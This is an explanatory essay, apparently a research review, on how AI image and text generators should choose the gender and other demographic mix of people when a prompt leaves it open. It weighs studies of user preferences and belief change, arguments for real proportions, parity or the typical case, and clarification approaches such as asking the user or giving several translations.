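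OpenAI has also changed how its image generator fills in missing details. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a short prompt before producing the picture. This could make a picture of a soldier in 1943 more accurate, because the software can look up who served. For "a doctor", a language model may again determine who is shown. An audit would have to test the thinking and standard modes separately.

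## What users say they want, and how exposure changes beliefs

Google said it had varied the people in Gemini's images because users around the world probably want that, but it offered no data. Richter and colleagues asked 719 people in the United States whether they prefer real gender proportions, an even split or extra pictures of the rarer gender. The sample was representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity.

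### Eleven mixes to choose from

Each participant first estimated 15 proportions in US society, in steps of ten percentage points. Six were the shares of men or women among chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers, thieves and terrorists. The other nine, such as the share of people with depression, disguised the purpose of the study. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the six groups and showed them 11 AI-generated images of that group. Each image contained ten people, and the number of women ranged from 0 to 10 across the images. Participants said which mix they found appropriate.

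On average, people chose a mix close to the one they believed to exist. The two didn't differ significantly for firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves. For chief executives, nurses and terrorists, the chosen mix was more balanced than the believed one, by 14 points for chief executives and about 10 for nurses, but the average was still well short of an even split.

Individual answers were much less uniform. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave each kind of answer, relative to their own estimate.

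| Group | Same mix as believed | Even split | Majority reversed | Smaller majority than believed | Larger majority than believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 18 | 5 | 16 | 43 | 12 |
| Firefighters | 32 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 37 |
| Nurses | 26 | 9 | 12 | 29 | 18 |
| Kindergarten teachers | 30 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 33 |
| Terrorists | 24 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| Thieves | 26 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 31 |
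| All six | 26 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 27 |

(The remaining 6% had estimated an even split or the wrong majority.)

In four of the six groups, participants most often chose a larger majority than they believed existed. Overall, 14% of participants chose ten people of the majority gender even though they thought the other gender made up part of the group. Richter and colleagues suspect that these participants wanted a typical example rather than a cross-section. Their main conclusion, that users want images to reflect reality as they perceive it, describes the averages well, but partly because participants who wanted a larger majority than they perceived offset those who wanted a smaller one.

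Some of the mismatches may be memory errors. Two-thirds of the answers in the last two columns differed from the participant's estimate by only one person in ten, and participants had given 15 estimates by then. If all of these were attempts to match, the share who wanted matching would rise from 26% to about 60%. But forgetting should produce errors about equally in both directions. For chief executives, majorities smaller than the participant's estimate outnumbered larger ones by 43 to 12, while for firefighters the larger ones led by 37 to 14. Many participants probably did want something other than a match, and what they wanted depended on the job.

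The low figure for an even split is harder to dismiss, since choosing five men and five women requires no memory. More than twice as many people reversed the majority as chose an even split. Neither the participants' gender nor their score on a standard scale of sexist attitudes predicted their answers.

The researchers also estimated how closely individual answers followed beliefs within the same group. When one participant estimated the share of men to be ten percentage points higher than another did, the share the first participant considered appropriate was only 4.5 points higher on average. If people wanted the mix to match their beliefs exactly, the difference would be ten points. Random errors in people's estimates shrink this difference, so the result doesn't refute matching, but beliefs leave much of the variation in answers unexplained.

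Richter and colleagues studied only gender, and only among Americans, so the results can't be carried over to race, which caused most of the trouble with Gemini. They also note that people might answer differently after thinking about the principles behind each option, and that preferences alone can't determine which mix is ethically appropriate.

### Believed proportions and real ones

Participants thought that men made up 24% of nurses and 21% of kindergarten teachers. In 2025 Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, men are 12.7% of registered nurses and 2.9% of preschool and kindergarten teachers. The paper uses the word "kindergartner", which usually means a child in American English, so confusion may have raised the second estimate. Participants also thought that 82% of firefighters were men, which is probably too low because the job is overwhelmingly male.

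Participants guessed that 80% of chief executives are men. That is too low for the 500 largest US companies, where Richter and colleagues put the figure at about 90%. It is too high for US hospitals, as *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* cites data in which men run 73% of them.

So people overestimate how mixed the job is, at least for nurses and kindergarten teachers. The answer scale explains part of this, because someone who is unsure about a share near zero can only guess too high. But it can hardly explain an 18-point error for kindergarten teachers.

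Matching what users believe is therefore a different goal from matching the workforce. Participants believed on average that 24% of nurses were men but, because they leaned towards balance, found about 35% appropriate. A model that followed the labour statistics would show these users one man among eight nurses. According to the paper's title, users prefer real proportions over idealized ones, but the share of men they preferred for nurses is 22 points above the real share and only 15 below an even split.

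These underestimates run against an influential theory of stereotypes. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, propose that people judge a group by its most *representative* types, meaning those with a high value of

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{type}\mid\text{group})}{\Pr(\text{type}\mid\text{comparison group})}$$

The types most representative of a group come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. For example, people think of Floridians as elderly because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of older people. But only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, and the largest age group is 19 to 44. On this account, a stereotype exaggerates a real difference.

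Suppose people multiply each real share by this ratio, though the theory allows other weights. If men are 80% of engineers and 50% of the comparison group, their weight is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, and the weight for women is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. People would then believe that 94% of engineers are men (1.28 / 1.36). Guidance in image generators uses the same kind of ratio, so a guidance scale of 2 would have the same effect in this example.

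The estimates for nurses and kindergarten teachers don't fit this prediction. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on gender is mixed. Many studies have found roughly accurate beliefs about gender and race, while others have found exaggeration or underestimation. The evidence for exaggeration is stronger for beliefs about age and politics.

People may also exaggerate more when they choose a picture than when they estimate a number. Someone can know that some firefighters are women and still feel that a picture of firefighters should show men. But exaggerating an inaccurate belief can bring the picture closer to the truth. A participant who thought 80% of kindergarten teachers were women and chose a picture of ten women came within three percentage points of the real share.

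### Choosing a single picture

A user who needs one picture of one person doesn't see the mix that a set of ten people shows. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) studied a similar situation using Google's image search. They arranged search results into sets of eight, ranging from all men to all women, and asked people to pick one picture to represent the occupation in a hypothetical business presentation.

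People tended to pick pictures of the occupation's majority gender. Those pictures often looked better, since pictures of women construction workers, for example, were often sexualised caricatures. But the preference remained after the researchers controlled for how professional, competent, attractive or inappropriate each person looked. For an occupation with a 90 to 10 split, their estimates imply that the odds of choosing a given picture were roughly twice as high if it showed the majority gender, so people choosing from four men and four women would pick the majority gender about two-thirds of the time.

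Kay and colleagues describe this as stereotype exaggeration, but two-thirds is well below 90%. If many people each chose one picture from such a balanced set, the chosen pictures would be more mixed overall than the occupation is.

They also asked people to rate how well each whole set matched the search term. Sets scored higher when they included more of the gender that dominates the job. However, they assumed in their analysis that ratings rise or fall steadily with the share of women. Under that assumption, the best set for nearly any job contains a single gender, so the result can't show whether people wanted the real mix or a more extreme one. Richter and colleagues could tell the difference because they let people choose from every mix.

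### How far pictures shift estimates

Kay and colleagues also tested whether pictures change what people believe. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, saw a set of search results with an altered mix, and then gave a new estimate. Their initial estimates were fairly good, with the real shares accounting for about 72% of the variation. The new estimates followed the equation

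$$\text{new estimate} = 0.07 + 0.80 \times \text{old estimate} + 0.07 \times \text{share of women in the set}$$

Replacing an all-male set of pictures with an all-female one therefore raises participants' estimate of the share of women by seven percentage points. Any realistic change in the mix would have a smaller effect. The seven-point figure also has a wide margin of error, from roughly two to twelve points. Participants answered on the page immediately after the pictures, so the experiment can't show how long the shift lasted.

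A later experiment compared pictures with text. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had 423 Americans search Google. One group searched for images of occupations, another for descriptions of occupations in news articles, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants uploaded what they had found and rated the gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men.

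The average strength of these associations, ignoring direction, was 0.06 higher in the image group than in either of the others. The text and control groups barely differed, probably because the descriptions often left gender out. But images had a stronger effect even when the text did mention gender, with an average strength of 0.41 compared with 0.35.

The effect was much larger for some occupations. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after looking at images.

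A stronger association isn't necessarily less accurate. Participants rated which gender they associated with a job but didn't estimate the share of men and women in it, so the researchers couldn't compare the ratings directly with the workforce. If people overestimate the share of men in nursing, a stronger association between nursing and women could bring their beliefs closer to the facts. The experiment also used whatever Google returned, without varying the gender mix. A set of nurses that matched real proportions would be 87% women and might also strengthen the association.

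Across 685 occupations, men averaged about 57.5% of the faces in Google's image results and 54% of the workers in official US data. This gap is much smaller than those found in many audits of image generators, so experiments with search results may understate the effect of AI images, though they may overstate it if people trust AI images less than search results.

The only evidence of a lasting effect comes from a test of implicit bias, which measured how quickly participants paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days after the searches, the image group still showed a stronger bias than the control group. The difference between the image and text groups wasn't statistically significant immediately after the searches. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results suggestive, partly because researchers dispute how reliable such tests are.

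### A difference that may hardly exist

Pictures can also shift beliefs about age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women consistently appeared younger than men. US census data show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce as a whole.

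They repeated the search experiment with 459 people, this time asking for the average age of workers in each occupation. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than the control group, and those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. These effects imply a gap of about 2.4 years between the two groups, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.5-year gap the paper reports from directly comparing them.

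A more careful comparison adjusted for the occupation and the participant. People in the control group, who saw no pictures of workers, guessed 2.15 years younger for jobs they thought of as women's. In the image group, the gap between pictures of women and men was 0.84 years wider. Most of the association therefore existed before the experiment, as in the study by Kay and colleagues, where earlier beliefs had a much larger effect than the pictures. Participants also chose which picture to upload, so some may have picked a young woman because they already imagined young women doing the job.

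Language models make the same association. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. When the model chose the applicant's gender, men were 1.3 years older than women in the same occupation. When the prompt supplied a name, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. When the model scored the CVs, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women.

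The census data don't break down age by both gender and occupation, so it is hard to tell how far the ages in these CVs are from reality. In a profession that women have entered only recently, women may in fact be younger than men on average.

### Three policies and a moving target

Kay and colleagues used their results to compare three policies for image search: exaggerating the real majority (the *stereotype model*), matching labour statistics (the *reality model*) and moving towards parity (the *balanced model*). They expected exaggeration to please users in the short term but make their beliefs less accurate. Real proportions would lower perceived quality only slightly and could improve people's estimates. Balanced results would probably seem worse at first, but over time people might come to see occupations as more evenly mixed, and the results might then look normal.

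The long-term predictions rely on *cultivation theory*, which holds that repeated exposure to television shapes how people see the world. None of the three experiments tested repeated exposure over months or years. But if the theory also holds for generated images, user preferences will shift over time, because people choose mixes close to what they believe and the images gradually change those beliefs.

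The estimates for nurses complicate the case for balance. If people believe there are nearly twice as many male nurses as there are, seeing equal numbers of men and women would make their estimates less accurate. By the equation above, one evenly split set would leave the estimated share of men about 2.6 percentage points higher than a set with the real mix. A more equal image of nursing might still encourage men to become nurses, but none of these experiments measured career choices.

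## The arguments for real proportions, for a chosen target and for the typical case

Surveys of which pictures people prefer can't determine which default a developer ought to choose. Richter and colleagues sorted the research on image generators by the standard each paper uses. Many audits count any deviation from labour statistics as bias, while others treat an even split between men and women as correct. A few authors discuss deliberately over-representing groups that have long been excluded. Most of these papers adopt a standard without defending it, so the best arguments for each position often come from other work.

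### Real proportions

A thousand stories about individual engineers can leave a false impression of how many engineers are women, even though no single story makes a claim about that. A newspaper could mislead its readers about crime in the same way by printing only true reports of burglaries by foreigners. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system *narrowly* truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, and *broadly* truthful if it also avoids misleading people with true statements, is well calibrated and is open about the limits of its knowledge. A generator that draws only male engineers states nothing false, but it arguably isn't broadly truthful.

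Evans and colleagues used "truthful" and "honest" to describe statements in language, and Richter and colleagues extend the terms to pictures. A mix of people is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it reflects what the model learned from its data. By that standard, a model that has learned the real share of women among software developers, 20%, but depicts 85% of them as women is neither truthful nor honest.

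The extension is doubtful, though. Evans and colleagues propose enforcing only narrow truthfulness, because broad truthfulness is too vague for clear rules, and a rule about what 1,000 pictures imply would concern broad truthfulness. Readers also know that stories are invented, and each reader sees only a few stories.

They prefer narrow rules because they want standards that outsiders can check, and that does help the case for real proportions. An auditor can compare a model's output with a published figure, but not with a goal as vague as "more diverse". An even split is just as easy to check, though, so this argument doesn't favour real proportions over parity.

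Their idea of negligence is easier to apply here. A *negligent falsehood* is a statement that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The equivalent would be an output distribution far from a figure that the model can state correctly. A model with no reliable figure, for example on bakers in ancient Rome, wouldn't be negligent. Evans and colleagues also want penalties to rise sharply with severity. Under that rule, generating 1,000 engineers with no women among them would be a serious failure, while including 250 women instead of 200 would hardly matter.

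Matching also limits the developer's influence over how people picture society. A company that chooses what share of people in billions of images are women is sending a social message. If it uses official statistics, it at least doesn't choose the message itself. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture whichever institution decides what counts as true, and the same could happen to whoever sets demographic targets.

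The most common objection is that matching makes inequality look natural. Van der Linden and colleagues raise it themselves and treat labour statistics as a description of the workforce, not an ideal. If employers have kept women out of engineering, pictures in which 20% of engineers are women show the imbalance but not the exclusion that caused it. Defenders of matching can reply that pictures in which half the engineers are women hide the exclusion, and viewers might conclude that there is nothing left to fix. Matching would also show more women than many models do by default, since models often depict nearly every worker in a male-dominated job as a man.

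The statistics needed may also not exist. US labour tables leave out non-binary people, and the ones that van der Linden and colleagues used don't combine race with gender, so they have no figure for Black women either. A developer who matches those tables strictly would in effect set the share of non-binary engineers at zero. Rough estimates from other surveys would be better, but then the target would no longer be an official figure that anyone can look up.

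### Which doctors?

Even where good statistics exist, the developer has to choose among them. The table shows how many of 1,000 stories about "a doctor" would be about women if the stories matched different reference populations. The US figure comes from the labour data that van der Linden and colleagues used. The others come from publications and data of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, including *Women make up most of the health sector workers* (2017).

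| Reference population | Share of women | Women in 1,000 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and Korea, 2023 | around 25% | about 250 |
| OECD average, 1990 | 29% | 290 |
| OECD average, 2000 | 38% | 380 |
| OECD average, 2015 | 46% | 460 |
| United States, 2023 | 46% | 460 |
| OECD average, 2023 | over 50% | over 500 |
| Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, 2023 | over 70% | over 700 |

The OECD average leaves out most of the world's people, including those in India and China, and OECD averages usually give Estonia as much weight as the United States. Calculating a global share would require data from many countries that count doctors less carefully.

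For doctors, the choice of population matters far more than the choice between matching real proportions and showing equal numbers of men and women. The US share of women is four points from an even split, while the Baltic and Japanese shares are at least 45 points apart. The choice of population also determines whether the typical doctor is a man, as in the United States and Japan, or a woman, as in Latvia and, since 2023, in the OECD average.

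Figures also go out of date. The OECD average for women's share of doctors was at least 12 percentage points higher in 2023 than in 2000. A single figure for all doctors can also be wrong for a particular scene, because women remain under-represented in surgery.

In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) takes this objection further, arguing that a generic scene has no correct demographic profile. A technology conference in Silicon Valley would have a different mix of people from one in Nairobi, so if the prompt names no place, there is no standard for the picture to match.

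That seems too strong. The figures can rule out many answers for "a doctor", even though they can't identify a single right one, and none of the populations in the table would justify 1,000 men. A developer can also have the software draw a setting from a stated list of countries, then use that country's share. With half the stories set in the United States and half in Latvia, at least 58% of the doctors would be women, and every story would fit its setting. Someone still has to write the list, and the user's own country is only a fallback, since an American who asks for a story set in a Riga hospital needs the Latvian figure.

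Matching also requires a decision about whom to count. Ferreira had ChatGPT write short scenes about pastors, rappers, judges and poets, and then illustrate them with DALL·E 3. The main character was a man in 76 of the 80 pictures, but 60 of them had women in the background. An audit that counted everyone would record many women but wouldn't show that they were mostly onlookers.

### A chosen target

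In *Generative Discrimination*, a legal analysis focused on EU law, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of harmful output. The first is a single insult or demeaning picture, which can do harm by itself. The second, *inadequate representation*, becomes visible only across many outputs, as when a generator asked repeatedly for heart surgeons nearly always draws white men. They call it an open question whether AI should copy the statistics or follow a preferred norm, such as the makeup of the whole society or an even higher share of historically under-represented groups. They favour depicting a more equitable society, with allowance for differences between countries.

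Hacker and colleagues also argue that an image generator can harm people even if they can use it as freely as everyone else. They draw a comparison with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools were unequal even if their buildings and teachers' salaries were the same, because segregation itself made Black children feel inferior. Similarly, an image generator may work equally well for everyone, but if every chief executive it draws is a white man, other people learn that its designers didn't have them in mind. The researchers stress that they don't consider the two harms equally serious, and use the comparison to show that the law can recognise an injury even when nobody is denied a job or a loan.

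This is a strong argument against leaving a group out, but a weaker one for any particular target. The harm in the example comes from a group's near-total absence, which matching real proportions would fix in most occupations. The argument gives little reason to prefer that 50% of generated engineers be women rather than 20%.

The argument from aspirations supports showing more women engineers than currently exist. If pictures of them encourage girls to become engineers, they could help to change the real number. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people who didn't see themselves in a profession were less likely to think it attainable, while role models who defied a stereotype raised motivation and confidence. This research is about role models in general, though, and an invented engineer in a stock picture may have a much smaller effect than a real one.

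A related argument is that generated pictures and stories end up on the web and become training data for later models. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each model learned only from the previous model's output and squared the odds each time. A share of 80% men would become 94% and then 99.6%. This is a good reason not to exaggerate, but either matching or parity would prevent the increase. Matching would keep the share at 80%, while parity would set it at 50% and leave later models without the real figure unless they learned it from another source.

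Supporters of a chosen target also point out that developers can't avoid choosing. A company that changes nothing accepts the mix its training data and tuning produced, even though it could have changed it. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) built a tool that steers Stable Diffusion towards one gender and away from the other. A random draw, which can follow any distribution, decides the direction for each picture. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that these choices are unusually visible, since many users can test a model's output and dispute it.

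#### Parity beyond two groups

Parity is easy to define for men and women. Friedrich and colleagues use a common definition of fairness called *statistical parity*. Applied to firefighters and gender, it requires that

$$P(\text{firefighter}\mid\text{woman}) = P(\text{firefighter}\mid\text{man})$$

In other words, the women in a set of pictures are as likely as the men to be firefighters, so the firefighters have the same gender mix as the whole set. If half the people in the set are women, half the firefighters are too.

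For a racial group that makes up 10% of the set, the same definition gives 10% of the firefighters. But to achieve parity, Friedrich and colleagues give every group the same probability, or 20% each if there are five racial groups. The two rules give similar results for gender, because men and women are about equally numerous, but different results for almost everything else. "Parity" for race could therefore mean either equal shares or shares that match the population.

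Equal shares also depend on how someone draws the categories. Friedrich and colleagues tried their method on three age groups (under 20, 20 to 39, and 40 or over) and aimed for a third of the workers in each. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, people aged 16 to 19 were 3.4% of employed Americans in 2025, so the target overstates the youngest group about tenfold. If the researchers had split the oldest group in two, people aged 40 or over would have gone from a third of the pictures to half.

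The problem grows when several traits have to be balanced at once, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge. Two genders, five racial groups and three age groups make 30 combinations, each with a share of 3.3%. Hacker and colleagues think it is impractical to represent every group equally in every context, and ask only for more diversity than current models offer. That goal is more realistic, but an auditor can't use it to decide when a model is diverse enough.

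#### Who picks the target?

Researchers who build these tools often leave the choice of distribution to others. *FairGen* (2025) can hold an image generator to any distribution but explicitly leaves open which one is fair. Friedrich and colleagues assume an even split for their tests and let users set a different one. They also suggest that temporarily over-representing a group, for instance in advertisements, could raise awareness of discrimination.

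Hacker and colleagues propose that the law could require AI providers to offer a range of levels of inclusiveness, above a minimum, from which businesses that build products on a model would choose. They consider a general legal duty to produce specific inclusive content largely unsuitable, partly because of free speech. Their proposal spreads the decision among more people, but someone still has to set the minimum. Matching real proportions also requires someone to choose a reference population, although a developer who has to use a published figure has less freedom than one who can pick any number.

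A chosen target can also mislead people when they need facts. Hacker and colleagues cite Gemini's racially diverse Nazi soldiers as a case where correcting bias conflicted with historical accuracy. A developer can avoid the worst cases by applying the target only where the prompt leaves a trait open, but the target can still mislead there. If a news site wants a picture of a typical engineering office for an article on how few engineers are women, showing equal numbers of men and women would contradict the article.

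### The typical case

There is a reasonable case for showing the majority when someone needs a single illustration, though none of the authors discussed here defends always doing so. Details that the user didn't ask for should stay in the background, and unusual details attract attention. Ferreira uses the sociological term *marked* for traits that people notice as exceptions. If a two-line story includes a male nurse, some readers will wonder why the nurse is a man. A writer can avoid that question by making the nurse a woman. The majority answer is also the best single guess, and some of the people Richter and colleagues surveyed preferred pictures with only the majority gender.

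But a default serves millions of users, so the policy removes the minority altogether. It also helps to create the expectation that is used to justify it. Male nurses stand out partly because people rarely see them in pictures and stories, and a rule against showing them would make them stand out more. Switching products may not help, because Van der Linden and colleagues found similar defaults in three of the four models they studied, which they describe as an "algorithmic monoculture".

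The argument for the typical case is weakest where the majority is small. Guessing that an American doctor is a man is wrong 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The policy would remove all 460 women to gain four percentage points of accuracy. A person with every typical trait may be unusual. If 60% of workers have each of three traits, and the traits are independent, only 22% have all three.

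Recognisability is a better argument for typical clothes and tools than for a typical gender. A hard hat and blueprints identify an engineer whether the person is a man or a woman.

### Can a sound guess wrong someone?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about real people. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman mistook him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the Black men in the building that evening worked there, her guess was statistically reasonable, yet many people would say that she wronged him.

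In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), Tamar Szabó Gendler argues that living in a society structured by race impairs the thinking of people who reject racism. They either fail to take in some information about base rates, or take it in and have to spend effort resisting the associations it creates.

Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can wrong someone even if the evidence supports it. On her view, a waiter who assumes from a diner's race that the diner will tip badly wrongs the diner, even if the statistics are accurate and the waiter's service is no worse. Many philosophers think instead that the wrong lies in how people act on such beliefs.

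In *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that the fault lies in accepting a generalisation about someone, which means treating it as settled and ruling out the alternative. One of her examples is assuming that a Salvadoran man at a school is a janitor because most Salvadorans there are. A high estimate of the probability can be reasonable, but acceptance requires more justification when mistakes are more harmful, and these mistakes repeatedly harm members of the same group.

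These arguments apply directly when a model writes about a real person. If a user asks for a letter about "my surgeon, Dr Novak" and the model writes "he", it may be wrong, because Dr Novak may be a woman. Matching real proportions doesn't help here, because writing "she" at random in a quarter of such letters would produce more mistakes than always writing "he".

Basu's argument doesn't apply here because an invented engineer can't be wronged, but Bolinger's partly does. Making 20% of a model's engineers women treats it as probable that an engineer is a man, while making all of them men treats it as certain. The second policy could harm real women if readers come to expect engineers to be men and assume the same of the next one they meet. The size of this harm depends on how strongly stories and pictures affect beliefs, and the measured effect of a single set of pictures is small. Bolinger's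 argument is therefore a reason against always showing the majority, but it does little to help choose between matching and parity.

Gendler's dilemma is, in principle, easier for a machine to escape. A developer could let the model learn that 20% of engineers are women and separately tell it to portray women and men in roughly equal numbers when it writes about engineers. But Dierking and colleagues found that training a model too hard toward a default can also damage its knowledge.

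### Four tasks

The three positions conflict less once the purpose of the output is clear. In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about audits. They sort uses of image generators by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act and argue that the same gender skew can matter much more in one setting than in another. Their high-risk example is police imagery. If a witness never mentioned a suspect's gender and the generator fills it in, the picture may influence the investigation. None of the three positions would justify that picture, because it is supposed to show one real person.

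*Simulated survey respondents* are the clearest case for real proportions, because they are used to estimate what a population thinks. Suppose 80% of a profession are men, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women support a new rule. True support is 56%. A sample split evenly between men and women would give an estimate of 50%, and an all-male sample would give 60%.

Parity can still be useful for such a survey if the researcher corrects for it. Pollsters often interview extra members of small groups to get more reliable results for those groups, then give each member less weight. With equal numbers of men and women, weighting each man by 1.6 and each woman by 0.4 gives 56% again. The researcher still has to choose which population to study, but the research question normally determines that.

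*Patient cases for teaching* are more complicated, because real proportions may teach badly when a disease is rare in one gender. If 5% of patients are men, a student who reads 20 cases drawn in that proportion has a 36% chance of seeing none about a man. Raising the share of men to 25% cuts that chance to 0.3%. For heart failure, GPT-4 made 90% of patients men, which is wrong whether the target is real proportions or parity, because about half of real patients are women.

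The student also needs to know that the disease is rare in men, or the extra cases will cause false alarms. A course can prevent this by stating the real rate alongside the cases. An experiment could help decide how many extra cases to include by measuring which mix leads to the fewest missed diagnoses. The choice is also partly a value judgement, because a mix that helps students recognise the disease in men may leave them with less practice on women, who are most of the patients.

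Luna and colleagues place educational images in the lowest of their risk groups and public health images one level higher. Patient cases belong to both categories. This suggests that what people will later do with what they learned is a better guide to how much a task's proportions matter than the task's label.

A single stock image of an engineer can't match a distribution. The user only needs a picture that is recognisable and suits its purpose, and either a man or a woman will usually do. The argument for showing the typical case is strongest here, but the company that runs the generator is still choosing a rule for millions of pictures.

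The choice between 20% and 50% women then depends on what the company thinks its pictures are for. Real proportions are the better default if the pictures are meant to document the profession, but a company could reasonably show more women than the profession has if they are closer to advertising or recruitment.

The choice of proportions depends more on values in *a children's story* than in other kinds of output. Parents don't use these stories as a source of statistics, and the argument from aspirations is strongest for readers who haven't yet chosen a career. If the characters are animals with jobs, there is no base rate to match. Facts still limit stories set in a real time and place, such as a Victorian coal mine, but most stories for young children have no such setting.

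Parity is the simplest target here, and it avoids the near-absence of female animals that Finkley and colleagues found, but other targets are also defensible. Some parents would like more girls than boys in heroic roles, to make up for older books, and others would want a story about a fire station to resemble their local one. A developer can't use labour statistics or experiments to determine which of these parents is right.

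## Asking, stating the assumption or giving several answers

A developer doesn't know whether a parent wants the hero of a bedtime story to be a girl, but the parent might. The remaining goal for defaults is to show users when their request leaves a trait open. A model can do this in five ways.

| Form | Example reply to "write a short story about an engineer" |
|---|---|
| Ask a question | "Should the engineer be a man or a woman, or doesn't it matter?" |
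| State the assumption | A story about Maria, with a note below it: "I made the engineer a woman, but I can change that." |
| Give several versions | Two openings, one about Maria and one about David |
| Keep the trait unspecified | A story told by the engineer, in which nobody mentions gender |
| Report the distribution | "About one in five US engineers is a woman", with an offer to write about either |

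Some of these approaches still need a default. If a model writes 1,000 stories and all of them are about men, stating that assumption in each one doesn't change the count. Giving one version for each gender produces parity, even if nobody intended it. If the model asks, the distribution depends on what users choose, and it could be more or less lopsided than the workforce.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* shows Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, responding in two of these ways. The paper gives five of the model's ordinary completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and", which alternate between "she" and "he". Two of the five nurses are male, about three times the real US share. With one of its internal features artificially altered, the model instead described the distribution without giving a number. It explained that people typically use "she" because nursing has historically been a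 female-dominated job, and added that there are many male nurses.

### Ambiguous sentences, then and now

Early chatbots rarely asked for clarification, stated their assumption or gave several answers. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) wrote 15 sentence patterns, such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift", and asked four models who was late. Grammatically, "she" could be either person. Each pattern had four versions, covering both orders of the occupations and both "he" and "she", so a model that always picked the subject of the sentence would show no gender effect. Each model got all 60 sentences three times.

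The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". (The paper's abstract gives the range as three to six.) They mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time. They could answer against the stereotype when the sentence made clear who the pronoun referred to, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", where their accuracy was 97% to 99%.

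A stereotyped reading can still be the better guess. Women are about 46% of US doctors and 87% of nurses, so if the doctor and the nurse are equally likely to be late, "she" means the nurse about 65% of the time. But answering only "the nurse" doesn't tell the user that it has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

The models often recognised the ambiguity when prompted. When Kotek and colleagues asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the models agreed in 64% to 85% of cases, and the fourth in 26%. One model gave a single reading over 99% of the time, but then called the sentence ambiguous in more than 80% of its explanations. Other explanations were plainly wrong. For two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, a model explained that "he" meant the professor because that was the closest noun, and gave the same reason for reading "she" as the teaching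 assistant. The researchers want models to signal uncertainty in the first answer, since few users will ask for an explanation.

Later tests with other sentences have found similar behaviour. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Italian, ChatGPT took "she" to mean the manager rather than the assistant 3% of the time, and "he" 94% of the time. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) gives examples in which models correctly resolved a sentence against the stereotype, but chose the stereotyped occupation in most of ten attempts once the sentence contained a language learner's mistakes. The models again gave grammatical reasons. These are selected examples, so they show that the failure still happens but not how often.

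### Two translations instead of one

Google Translate has given several versions of some translations since 2018. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so the sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes how Google's software used to translate it as "he is a doctor" but translated the equivalent sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) attributes this to biased examples from the web combined with a design that allowed only one translation per query.

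Google Translate's new design showed both a feminine and a masculine translation. According to Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, the feature began with phrases and sentences from Turkish to English, and with single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

Giving both translations works well because they are short and differ by only a word or two, so readers can compare them quickly. Two complete stories about an engineer would take twice as long to read, and covering race and age as well would multiply the number of versions. Even for gender alone, two versions leave out non-binary people. PPC Land's *google translate now providing translations in both genders* reports that Google was still considering how to include them.

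### Questions about pictures

Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Elephant Flying?*, put a small language model in front of an image generator to deal with ambiguous prompts. Some were grammatically ambiguous, such as "an elephant and a bird flying". Others, such as "doctor talking to a nurse", didn't specify the people's gender, age or skin colour. Of the 1,200 prompts in their benchmark, 355 were mainly of this second kind.

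The language model either asked a question or listed possible scenes to choose from, and the researchers added the user's answer to the prompt. It was somewhat better at writing questions than at listing scenes. Human raters judged a sample of 400 images from two generators and found that images from clarified prompts matched the intended scene more often overall, although clarification made some kinds of grammatical ambiguity worse.

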